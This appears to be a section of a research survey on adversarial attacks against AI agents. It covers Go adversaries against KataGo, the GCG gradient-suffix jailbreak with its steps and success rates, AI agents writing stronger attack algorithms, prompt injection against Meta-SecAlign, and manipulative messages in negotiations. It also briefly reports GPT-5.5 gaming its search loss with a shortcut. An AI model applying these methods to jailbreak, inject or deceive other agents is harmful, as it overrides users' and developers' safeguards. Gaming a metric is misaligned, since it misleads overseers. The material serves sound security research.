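| Unpatched | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough. With only 50 games, the 72% could be off by about 12 percentage points in either direction. But KataGo still lost more often than it won at ten million visits, a setting at which it takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

This attack took far more computation than the passing attack, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo. The last stage of the adversary's training used much of it, because the victim searched so much that each practice game was slow. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

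### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer, information mostly passes between neighboring points on the board. Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works if the group is a line or branches like a tree. If the group is a ring, the total can travel around it and include the same liberties two or three times, so the group looks much safer than it is.

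As evidence, Wu points out that KataGo's errors usually disappear when someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the inner group stays surrounded. He also estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so self-play did little to train KataGo to count in a better way. He was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right.

Wang and colleagues found some support for it inside the network. When they changed a stone or two to break a ring, leaving the rest of the position almost the same, a few parts of the network's 26th layer responded very differently.

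Later evidence counts against the convolution part of Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer, which doesn't rely on passing information from neighbor to neighbor, and ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that play the way it does. That fits well with Wu's point that rings rarely come up. Training on ring positions helped KataGo resist this particular adversary, but not newly trained ones.

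### Bad at Go, good at beating KataGo

An attacker could also beat KataGo by being better at Go. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues looked for an ordinary player who loses to KataGo but beats the adversary that defeated it.

Tony Wang, the lead author and a novice at Go, played the adversary that captures rings and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he also beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in both of their games. The team put the ring adversary on a public Go server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games the server ranked it around 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

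These were not quite fair tests of the adversary, because its search predicted its human opponents' replies as if KataGo were playing. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the humans would have changed the results much, but they didn't test one.

In sample games against KataGo on *Adversarial policies in Go*, another page of the project's website, the adversary usually won by more than 100 points. When the attack failed, it lost by between 127.5 and 282.5 points, because it gives up most of the board to set its trap and has little left if the trap doesn't work. The adversary doesn't win by looking further ahead, since its win rate didn't improve when it used more than 600 visits.

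An agent's owner therefore can't judge the danger from a rival by how well the rival plays in general.

### Does it help to simulate KataGo exactly?

In its standard form, the adversary's search predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did no searching of its own. Wang and colleagues built a second version that ran KataGo's full search to predict each reply. This models KataGo perfectly except for the randomness in its search, but it takes far more computation because it multiplies the work of the adversary's search by KataGo's number of visits.

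For the passing attack, modeling KataGo exactly made a big difference only when KataGo searched very little. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the adversary won 88% of games when it simulated KataGo's search and 15% when it modeled only the network. Against KataGo with 16 visits, even the adversary that simulated the search won only 8%. With 16 visits, KataGo rarely made the mistake that the attack relied on, so predicting its moves more accurately didn't help much.

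Simulating KataGo exactly did not help the final version of the ring attack, which already won nearly every game without it. Wang and colleagues tested this up to 128 visits, the most that was practical. An earlier, less well-trained version did improve, winning all its test games when it simulated KataGo exactly.

Simulation also seems to help against much stronger opponents. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, the standard adversary lost nine. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, found that in five of those nine the adversary had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. Wang and colleagues replayed these five positions, simulating KataGo with different amounts of search. Simulating 10 visits was enough to find the right move in two positions, 100 visits in three, and 100,000 visits in all five. So an adversary that doesn't know how much an agent searches may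 still benefit from a rough guess.

The standard adversary's poor model of a searching victim also makes it harder to tell how well search protects KataGo. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but this could be because KataGo judged positions better or because the adversary predicted KataGo's moves less accurately. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. The test involved no adversary, so the improvement came from KataGo's better judgment.

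However, the adversary had learned to set a trap that a deeper search also missed. In games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, it captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save itself. After the adversary had trained against victims that searched more, this gap grew to 8.4 moves in its wins against KataGo with ten million visits. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

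### Beating programs the attacker never trained against

Wang and colleagues then tried the ring adversary on two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). The adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, so the predictions were often wrong.

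These win rates are low, but a player this weak should never win, and even the best humans almost never beat such programs. In the discussion below the LessWrong explainer, Tony Wang calculates that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank in the top 250. He also reports that the adversary won by capturing rings, so the other programs shared KataGo's weakness and its wins were not just luck.

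An attack can also fail to transfer between versions of the same program. As the passing adversary trained against the newest KataGo, its win rate against an older version fell to about 22%, even though the older version was weaker. An attack developed against an out-of-date copy could easily fail against the current version.

Humans used the ring attack against other programs much more successfully. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to play the strategy without computer help during play. He is a strong amateur, but no human would normally expect to beat these programs. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program then available on the server where they played. In the game he lost, he captured the ring but was too far behind elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at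 the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

One commenter on the LessWrong explainer objected that humans hadn't really beaten KataGo, because a computer had found the strategy for them at great expense. This is a reasonable point about human skill. Wang and colleagues needed a private copy of KataGo to discover the weakness, but once they had found it, Pelrine could exploit it using only the records of the adversary's games. Other players have since used the same strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could develop an attack on an open system and then use it against a closed one. Keeping an agent's weights secret therefore may not protect it if a similar agent's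 weights are public.

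## How do gradients find messages that control a language model?

The Go attackers learned from practice games without computing gradients through KataGo, but the best-known attacks on language models with public weights do use gradients. The attacker chooses a reply it wants from the model, then searches for text that makes this reply likely.

### Scoring a message

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so it also assigns one to any complete reply. Let x be the prompt, s the attacker's added text, and t₁, …, t_T the tokens of the reply the attacker wants. The probability of that reply is

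p(t | x, s) = p(t₁ | x, s) × p(t₂ | x, s, t₁) × … × p(t_T | x, s, t₁, …, t_(T−1))

The attacker looks for the s that minimizes the negative logarithm of this number, the token-forcing loss:

L(s) = −log p(t | x, s)

Suppose the target is a three-token acceptance, and the seller's model gives the three tokens probabilities of 10%, 80% and 90%. The whole reply has a probability of 7.2% and a loss of 2.63. If a different s raises the first probability to 20%, the reply becomes twice as likely and the loss falls to 1.94. Doubling the reply's probability always lowers the loss by 0.69, even if the initial probability is one in a million.

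Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used this loss to jailbreak chat models, which means making them answer requests that their developers had trained them to refuse. The attack added a 20-token suffix to the request. Its target was only an opening line that agrees to the request and restates it, since a model that begins this way usually goes on to answer. They didn't target a full answer because many different answers would do, and the attacker can't tell which one the model is most likely to give. A target of just "Sure" would have been too short, because a suffix could produce it by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke instead.

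### Why the attacker can't just follow the gradient

Gradient descent repeatedly changes each input number slightly in the direction that lowers a loss. This works well on images because a pixel can become a little brighter, but a text token can't be changed slightly. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of learned numbers, and the gradient shows how to adjust those numbers. However, the adjusted list almost never matches the embedding of a real token, and the attacker can only send real tokens.

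One way around this is to let each position hold a blend of many tokens, run gradient descent on the blend, and convert the result to real tokens. Zou and colleagues tested two earlier methods that also use continuous values, PEZ and GBDA. They used each method to try to make Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, output 100 specific strings, and neither method produced any of them exactly.

Trying every suffix is also out of the question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens.

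### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues' own method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, changes one token at a time and uses the gradient only to guess which changes are worth testing. To get a gradient for tokens, it represents each position in the suffix as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for every other token. The gradient then contains a number g for each token in the vocabulary. Replacing the current token c with another token w should change the loss by roughly

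ΔL ≈ g_w − g_c

If g_c is 0.3 and g_w is −0.9, for example, the estimate is that the loss will fall by 1.2, which would make the target about 3.3 times as likely. The estimate can be badly wrong, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and swapping a whole token is a large one. GCG therefore tests some of the promising swaps before choosing:

1. Compute the gradient for every token at every position in the suffix, using one backward pass.
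2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative values.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlists, each of which changes one token.
4. Run the model on all 512 altered suffixes to find their exact losses.
5. Keep the altered suffix with the lowest loss, and start again from there.

A 20-token suffix has 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible single-token swaps, so testing them all would take that many runs of the model at every step. GCG ranks them approximately with one backward pass, shortlists 5,120 and tests 512 of those, fewer than one in a thousand of all possible swaps. Over 500 steps that comes to 256,000 evaluations, which Nasr and colleagues give as an example of how slow and computationally demanding these attacks are. Computing the 500 gradients adds less than 1% to the computation. The rest goes into testing swaps, which requires only the model's output probabilities.

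GCG closely resembles AutoPrompt, a method from 2020 that picks one position at each step and tests swaps only there. GCG can test its 512 swaps anywhere in the suffix. With the same number of tests, GCG extracted 88% of the strings exactly from Vicuna-7B, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

The attacker can also look for one suffix that works on many requests, by adding up the losses and gradients for all of them. Zou and colleagues had more success when they started with a single request and added another each time the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

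### Results in 2023

Zou and colleagues report these attack success rates for GCG against two open models whose weights they used:

| Task | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Produce an exact string, with a separate suffix for each of 100 strings | 88% | 57% |
| Comply with a harmful request, with a separate suffix for each of 100 requests | 99% | 56% |
| Comply with 100 new requests, with one suffix optimized on 25 others | 98% | 84% |

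Against Llama-2, the shared suffix worked better than suffixes made for individual requests. This suggests that the individual searches often missed suffixes that would have worked.

The suffixes also transferred to commercial models whose weights Zou and colleagues didn't have. They optimized three suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open models, and made a fourth by joining those three. They tried all four on each of 388 requests and counted a request as a success if any suffix worked. The success rate was 86.6% against OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 46.9% against GPT-4, 66.0% against Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% against Anthropic's Claude 2. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests and GPT-4 with 8.0%.

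Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that over a 500-step run, transfer improved during the first half and then got worse, even as the loss on the open models kept falling.

### Later models and better searches

GCG has done less well against some later models. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested it on three and used GPT-4o to judge whether the replies were harmful. It succeeded on 62.6% of requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% to Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025.

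Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, but the three models also differ in how their developers trained them. Their search also made only 20,000 evaluations (100 per step for 200 steps), less than a tenth of the number in Zou and colleagues' original search.

Some of the apparent decline may come from stricter scoring. Many earlier studies counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that measure, the attack on Qwen2.5-0.5B would have succeeded 93.3% of the time instead of 62.6%.

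*TACS* (Xiao, 2026) gives a stronger reason to distrust low success rates. One GCG suffix worked on 20.5% of requests to Llama-3-8B. Xiao then changed only the rule for choosing among the tested swaps, to favor swaps likely to allow further progress over the one with the lowest immediate loss. With the same number of steps and tests, the success rate rose to 96.0%. Under the original rule, the success rate hardly improved after about step 350, even though the loss kept falling.

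This is a single-author preprint, but if the result holds up, most of Llama-3's apparent resistance to GCG came from a weakness in the search. Attacks on poker and Go programs had the same problem.

The improvement helped much less with transfer. Suffixes that Xiao optimized on Llama-3-8B with the original rule worked on 2.8% of requests to GPT-4, and those optimized with the new rule worked on 10.5%. Neither Xiao nor Tan and colleagues tested a closed model newer than GPT-4.

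### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

If better searches can raise an attack's success rate from 20% to 96%, anyone disclosing a model needs to know how quickly searches are likely to improve. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment that used AI agents to improve them. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of 33 published attack methods. In each round, the agent read the results so far, wrote a new algorithm to search for attack strings, ran it and used the outcome to plan the next one.

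Every algorithm had the same computing limit, so none could do better just by running longer. In the main experiment, the limit was 10^17 arithmetic operations per attack. That allows nearly 300,000 evaluations of a seven-billion-parameter model on 25 tokens of text, slightly more than GCG used in 2023.

The agent developed its algorithms by trying to make a model produce ten randomly drawn tokens, using a 15-token suffix and no other prompt. A random sequence has no meaning that a clever phrase could exploit, so the agent could lower the loss only by improving the search. Over 100 rounds, it worked on three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and the researchers switched models when progress stalled.

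For comparison, the researchers used Optuna, an automatic tuning program, to adjust the settings of the 25 best earlier methods, with 100 trials each. The agent's sixth algorithm had a lower loss than the best of these, and by the 82nd the loss was about a tenth as large.

The researchers then tried the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to follow the user's instructions and ignore any in untrusted text. In each of 50 tests, the user gave a harmless instruction about a document to which the attacker had added an order to print a particular word, followed by a 20-token suffix. The agent's best algorithms succeeded in all 50 tests, while the best tuned earlier method succeeded in 82%. On an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, the agent reached 84%. The researchers also ran the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 through the same process, and it produced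 an algorithm that reached 92%.

These were still white-box attacks. The algorithms carried over from the small models, but each had to compute new gradients through Meta-SecAlign's own weights to find its suffixes, so the result doesn't show that an attacker can break a model whose weights it doesn't have. It does suggest that disclosing weights carries a risk that grows over time, because a rival can keep them and wait for better algorithms. These algorithms were also inexpensive to develop. Each run used five A100 GPUs, and the subscriptions for the AI agents cost between $20 and $200.

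The agents made most of their progress by combining published methods and adjusting the settings, and they invented little. Claude's best loss on Qwen was 0.12 when it started from the full library and 2.12 when it started from GCG alone. Claude and Kimi independently settled on the same combination, built around a 2024 method that starts with a blend of tokens at each position and gradually forces each blend toward a single token. Cruder versions of this idea had failed completely in Zou and colleagues' tests.

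GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, found a shortcut instead. The suffix was longer than the target, so the search could start from a suffix that already contained the target. This gave a very low loss on the random strings, but it did worse than the tuned earlier methods against Meta-SecAlign.

Several details make the 100% less alarming than it sounds:

- The target was a single word, and the attacker's text openly asked for it.
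- To save memory, the researchers stored each of the large model's weights in only four bits, so they attacked a slightly altered copy.
- The new algorithms weren't better everywhere. On random targets for Llama-2-7B, the agent's 82nd algorithm had a loss of 4.49, while ordinary GCG managed 4.15.
- The attacks fed token numbers directly into the model. A rival in a negotiation sends text, which the agent's software splits into tokens again. The new tokens may differ from the ones that the search found, and the attack may then fail.

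*Claudini* also reports that the agents' algorithms succeeded up to 80% of the time against an open safety classifier from OpenAI, compared with less than 50% for all the earlier methods.

### From forbidden answers to accepted offers

A rival in a negotiation wants the agent to accept an offer, raise a bid or reveal the lowest price it would take, not to produce forbidden content. The token-forcing loss works for these goals too, because it doesn't depend on the target being harmful. Researchers have already used GCG for other purposes. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) uses it to make models reason for far longer than they need to, and *Chatter Attack* (2026) uses it to increase the cost of a model's replies.

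Bargaining resembles prompt injection more than jailbreaking. Nasr and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack by the user against the wishes of the model's developer, and a prompt injection as an outsider's attempt to make the system act against its user. A rival is such an outsider, because its messages enter the agent's input alongside the owner's instructions and it wants the agent to act against the owner's interests. The success against Meta-SecAlign is therefore more relevant to a discloser than the jailbreak results are.

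An attack would be easier in some ways for a rival in a negotiation than for someone attempting a jailbreak. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a negotiating agent has to be able to accept offers, so the rival doesn't have to overcome a general refusal. If the agent accepts by issuing a short fixed command, the rival can also target the exact output it wants, because the loss measures that command's probability directly. In a jailbreak, the loss measures the probability of an opening line, which is only a stand-in for the answer the attacker wants. This is one reason why a lower loss doesn't always make jailbreaks more successful.

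The rival's task would be harder in other ways because it doesn't see the agent's system prompt or private facts such as its owner's lowest acceptable price. It could write many plausible versions of this hidden text and look for a suffix that lowers the average loss over all of them. Zou and colleagues similarly optimized one suffix on 25 requests and found that it worked on most of 100 others, but they varied the requests, not the instructions behind them.

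An agent that reasons at length before it replies is also harder to attack, because its final decision depends on reasoning that the rival can't predict word for word. An owner who reads the messages might also notice a string of gibberish. To avoid this, *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) adds a term to the loss that keeps the text natural. Without this term, the optimized text became nonsensical and the model was more likely to treat it as suspicious.

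In that paper's task, an agent must choose among several software tools based on their descriptions, and the attacker writes a description that gets its own tool chosen. This task also resembles trade, because a seller whose listing competes with others for a buyer's agent is in much the same position. The paper gives one version of the attack that uses gradients and another that doesn't.

### Optimized messages in bargaining and trade

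No published experiment appears to have used another agent's weights to find a message that wins a negotiation. The closest experiments improve the attacker through practice alone. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play four economic games against six fixed language models, including another copy of GPT-5.2. Over five rounds, they rewrote the attacker's instructions and kept the versions that earned the most. They tried only around 60 sets of instructions for each opponent, and used only the payoffs to guide the search.

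In one game, two players divide 100 points, and each has a private cost of 30. A deal therefore leaves 40 points of profit to share, and both players get zero if they fail to agree. Before the search, the attacker earned about half of the 40. Afterward it earned the following averages over 20 games:

| Opponent | Attacker's profit | Opponent's profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.0 | −25.0 |
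| Qwen3-32B | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

All six models lost points on average, though they could have scored zero by walking away. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 points out of 100 when it had to give up 30 to take part. GPT-5.2 lost more than Kimi-K2 did, although it looks the most robust when judged only by the attacker's profits. The average scores of GPT-5.2 and the attacker add up to 26 instead of 40, which would be consistent with GPT-5.2 refusing a deal in about a third of the games and losing around 20 points in each of the rest.

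Wang, Politi and colleagues emphasize that the attacker mostly used ordinary bargaining tactics, such as extreme opening offers, false deadlines and invented constraints. Their own examples look less ordinary, because four of the six groups into which they sorted the attacker's messages in this game involve fake official notices or instructions, including a false claim that the software displays the two players' shares the wrong way around. Unlike most GCG suffixes, these messages are readable English, and a person could reuse them against other agents.

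Training can also improve the attacker's whole policy. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to bargain as a buyer. Against a seller that pleaded desperately for a higher price, the trained model captured about 70% of the available gains, up from 15% before training.

Even unoptimized messages can control a language model. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) put manipulative text into the descriptions of simulated businesses, which customers' agents read before choosing where to spend money. The strongest models mostly resisted, but some weaker ones sent all their payments to the manipulative business when its description contained injected instructions.

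An attacker may not need to give the model instructions. According to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), an attack called *Market Signal Injection* (2026) shifted the decisions of pricing agents by changing the format of numbers, the order of competitors or the accompanying commentary, but not the underlying figures. *Fake News, Real Crashes* itself studies false information aimed at trading agents. These agents now handle real money, and in 2026 the brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect language-model agents to their accounts.

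## How much do weights add to what queries already allow?

An attacker with an agent's weights can do everything that an attacker with only queries can, so having the weights never makes an attack weaker. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), for example, describes white-box access as the strongest assumption about an attacker. We can't infer from this ranking how much the weights help. They might make an attack much stronger, or the attacker might do almost as well with queries alone.

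Measuring how much weights add requires attacking the same victims with the same budget and changing only whether the attacker can see the weights. Few published experiments make this comparison, and the answer depends on whether the victim plays a game, processes text or processes images.

### Reading a victim's activations in football

The best evidence that weights help comes from Casper and colleagues' simulated football matches. Each agent controlled a team of 11 players and chose among 19 actions. Casper and colleagues first trained 20 victims for 50 million time steps each, half of that time against a scripted opponent and half against another trained agent. They then froze the victims and trained attackers against them for another 50 million steps. An attacker gained 1 point for scoring, lost 1 for conceding, and gained 0.1 for each tenth of the pitch it moved the ball forward.

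The attackers differed only in what they saw at each step:

- The control attackers saw only the pitch.
- A second group also saw the victim's probability for each action and its estimate of how well it was doing.
- A third group saw the pitch and the activations in the last layer of the victim's network.
- A fourth group saw all of this.

Every group with extra information beat the control group. Chance alone would produce such a result about six times in a thousand for the group that saw probabilities and the victim's estimate, and about once or twice in 100,000 for the two groups that read activations. Those two groups also learned faster, playing as well after 5 million steps as the control attackers did after 50 million.

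The victim's network computes both its action probabilities and its estimate from that last layer, so attackers that read the layer's activations had the same information in a less processed form, plus whatever else the layer contained.

A tenfold saving in practice is large, but it didn't come from gradients. An attacker can't trace a gradient from the final score back through the game to its own moves, so these attackers learned by trial and error, with the activations as an extra input.

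The attacker also read the victim's network during play, not just while looking for weaknesses. At every step, the network processed the current state of the game, and the attacker saw the result before choosing its own action. This could help the attacker anticipate what the victim was about to do, even if the victim had no lasting weakness. The experiment doesn't separate this advantage from faster discovery of real weaknesses.

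A rival needs both the victim's weights and the victim's current observations to read its activations during play. If the rival has to guess a negotiating agent's private instructions and runs its copy of the agent on that guess, the resulting activations may differ from the agent's real ones.

Casper and colleagues found less benefit in two other experiments. With GPT-2, nine attackers that could read the model's activations learned faster than nine that couldn't, but the two groups did about equally well by the end of training. Both groups could also tamper with the activations, which a rival can't do to a live agent. In the other experiment, they trained a simulated running robot to withstand disturbances from an adversary. Letting the adversary read the robot's internals didn't make the robot clearly more robust. The tenfold reduction therefore comes from one game, where the attackers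 still needed 5 million steps.

Casper and colleagues expect white-box attacks to help developers more than their adversaries, because developers usually keep the weights to themselves. An agent loses this advantage if it shares its weights with a rival.

### Random search against gradient search

For language models, the closest comparison isolates the effect of gradients instead of activations. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) presents RAILS, a gradient-free attack. It works like GCG, but it chooses which token swaps to test at random instead of using gradients to shortlist them.

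Nurlanov and colleagues ran both attacks on Llama-2-7B, giving each a 20-token suffix and 250,000 evaluations of the model. The basic version of RAILS succeeded on 42% of harmful requests and GCG on 45%. The margins of error were four and five percentage points, so the experiment found no clear benefit from gradients. This is surprising because GCG's shortlist is meant to direct the search to the best swaps. The gradient may predict a swap's effect so poorly that the shortlist is little better than a random sample.

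RAILS needs more than the model's text. It uses the logits, the raw scores that a language model turns into probabilities for the next token, to calculate how likely the target reply is. A rival could run the basic attack through any service that returned these scores, but not through an ordinary chat window.

The full version of RAILS succeeded on 80% of requests. It makes three changes to the basic version:

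1. It uses a stricter loss, which gives no credit for later tokens of the target reply until the model's most likely output matches all the earlier ones.
2. It saves every suffix it tests and picks 100 at the end, half of them for their low loss and half from different points in the search. It then generates the model's complete reply to each one and uses a classifier to discard suffixes that didn't produce a harmful answer.
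3. It makes several attempts with the surviving suffixes instead of one.

The success rate was 77% without the stricter loss and 78% with only one attempt. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from choosing among the saved suffixes. By reading complete replies, the attacker can rule out suffixes that lead a model to begin with "Sure, here is" and then refuse.

An attacker could add the same selection step to GCG, so the 80% isn't evidence that random search beats gradients. Xiao's change to how GCG chooses among tested swaps produced a similar jump against Llama 3. In both cases, choosing better among candidates helped the attacker more than Nurlanov and colleagues found gradients could.

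The comparison is limited to one model from 2023 and one gradient method, the original GCG. The AI agents in *Claudini* wrote gradient-based algorithms that did much better than older methods on several targets, and random search might not match them. The test set also appears small. The main success rates that Nurlanov and colleagues report for RAILS are all multiples of about 2.4%, which suggests they used 41 requests.

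### Breaking defenses without gradients

Nasr and colleagues tested a much wider range of attacks. They took 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections and attacked them in four ways:

- gradient search;
- reinforcement learning, which trained a language model to write better attacks based on how well its earlier ones scored;
- an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising messages;
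- an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

Most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time, even though the developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. Gradient-based attacks contributed little to these results. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text.

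The paper reports both a gradient result and a reinforcement learning result for only one defense, RPO, which adds protective text to the model's prompt. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and the reinforcement learning attack 98%. Both rates are so close to 100% that the test could hardly show a difference between the two methods.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defense, and they didn't limit the attackers to equal amounts of computation. They weren't trying to measure the value of access to the weights. Their results show that an attacker can often succeed without gradients, but gradients might still have saved effort. The automated attackers also sometimes received more than the model's replies. Against detectors that screen messages, for example, they saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt.

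Human attackers succeeded in every scenario that Nasr and colleagues gave them. On a selected subset, they broke 100% of the cases, compared with 69% for the evolutionary search. This compares the combined efforts of hundreds of people with a single program, so it is little evidence of what one person could do. Still, the participants had only limited information about the systems they attacked, and none needed gradients.

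Information about the software around a model can also help an attacker. Full knowledge of how one defense worked raised the attack success rate against it from 76% to 95%. That knowledge came from the defense's published description and code, and a file of weights wouldn't contain it.

Comparing two papers' attacks on Meta-SecAlign can't show how much gradients help, because the attacks had different goals. Nasr and colleagues broke the model 96% of the time without gradients on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant carries out tasks with software tools and the attacker tries to make it misuse them. The best gradient-based algorithms in *Claudini* broke a version of the model 100% of the time, but they only had to make it print a particular word.

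### Substitutes for weights

A rival without the weights can try to make up for their absence by querying the victim or by using a different model.

Output probabilities are the most direct substitute for weights, since nearly all the computation in both GCG and RAILS goes into calculating how likely the target reply is. If the victim returns only text, the attacker can ask it which of two messages would achieve a goal more effectively, keep the better one, change it and ask again. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) reports that models are much better at this comparison than at rating a single message, and usually treat the question as harmless. Asking for a rating fails because models judge their own confidence poorly and often refuse to rate an attack.

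Each such comparison gives only a yes or no, which is much less information than an exact probability. In a negotiation, the rival would also have to ask the agent openly which of two arguments it found more persuasive. The agent could refuse to answer or lie, and its owner would have a record of the question.

An attacker can also use its queries to train another model. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to reword a text while keeping its meaning close to the original. On one task, judging how two sentences relate logically (such as whether one follows from the other), the attacker reduced the victim's accuracy to 2% within 20 queries. Against models that generate answers, training always made the attacker more effective, and the trained attacker beat a strong optimization method in four of six settings. The 20 queries presumably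 don't include those used for training, so the attacker would have done most of its practice before the attack began.

Other attackers build their messages on a similar model with public weights, without querying the victim first. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection* takes this approach and uses no information from the victim. Nurlanov and colleagues tried it with RAILS. Gradient-based attacks are hard to run on several models at once if the models split text into tokens differently. RAILS computes no gradients, so it can test each suffix on every model and favor those that work on all of them.

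They then tried up to 20 of the resulting prompts for each request on three commercial models:

| Open models used to build the attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 only | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

Nurlanov and colleagues compare RAILS with other methods using its best result against each commercial model, but these results come from different combinations of open models. The combination that worked best on GPT-3.5 was among the weaker ones on GPT-4, so an attacker that couldn't query its victim wouldn't know which to choose.

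When RAILS attacked open models directly, its success rates were between 90% and 100%. The commercial models differ from the open ones in more than access, so the gap doesn't isolate the value of having the victim's own weights. But Nurlanov and colleagues also found a sign that attacks overfit the model used to build them. Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on that model, while suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) adds that optimized suffixes transfer poorly to models with defenses.

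A rival can also build a substitute model by training it to imitate the victim. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with agents that play games and drive simulated cars. They recorded the score that the victim gave to every available action in many situations, then trained a second network to produce the same scores. They could then use the second network's gradients to compute an attack on the victim. In a driving simulator, this attack worked better than one computed on an agent that had learned the task independently.

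Imitation would suit a rival with long records of an agent's past deals, but the copy may act differently from the agent in situations the records don't cover.

### Why gradients help more with images

The belief that weights make attacks far stronger has better support in research on image classifiers than in research on language models. Nasr and colleagues note that simple gradient programs that needed little compute broke image classifier defenses far more reliably than any human could. Expert humans still routinely outperform such programs when attacking language models.

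He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, compared attacks on agents that play Atari games by looking at the screen. The attacks slightly change the pixels that the agent sees. He and colleagues built each attack twice, once with the victim's weights and once with a substitute agent that the attacker had trained itself. One victim averaged 355.8 points in the game Breakout when nobody attacked it. Its average scores under four of the attacks were as follows, with lower scores meaning a stronger attack:

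| Attack | Built with the victim's weights | Built with a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 34.3 | 118.3 |
| Skip | 31.5 | 88.5 |
| TSGE | 6.4 | 43.7 |
| AAT | 6.6 | 28.3 |

He and colleagues tried nine attacks on four victims in Breakout, and every attack did more damage with the weights than without them. FGSM, which takes a single gradient step on each frame, weakened the most when it had to use a substitute model. The team's own method, AAT, plans its changes over many frames, and it did more damage to each victim without the weights than FGSM did with them. So a better method can matter more than better access, even when the victim's inputs are images.

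This experiment measures the value of weights against no access to the victim at all. An attacker with queries can do better by estimating the gradient. Xiao and colleagues used the formula

gᵢ ≈ [L(s + δeᵢ) − L(s − δeᵢ)] / 2δ

where s is the image, L is the attacker's loss, and δeᵢ is a small change to pixel i alone. The attacker makes the pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and sees how much the loss changes. A frame of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 of them, so a full estimate takes 14,112 queries, compared with a single backward pass for an attacker with the weights.

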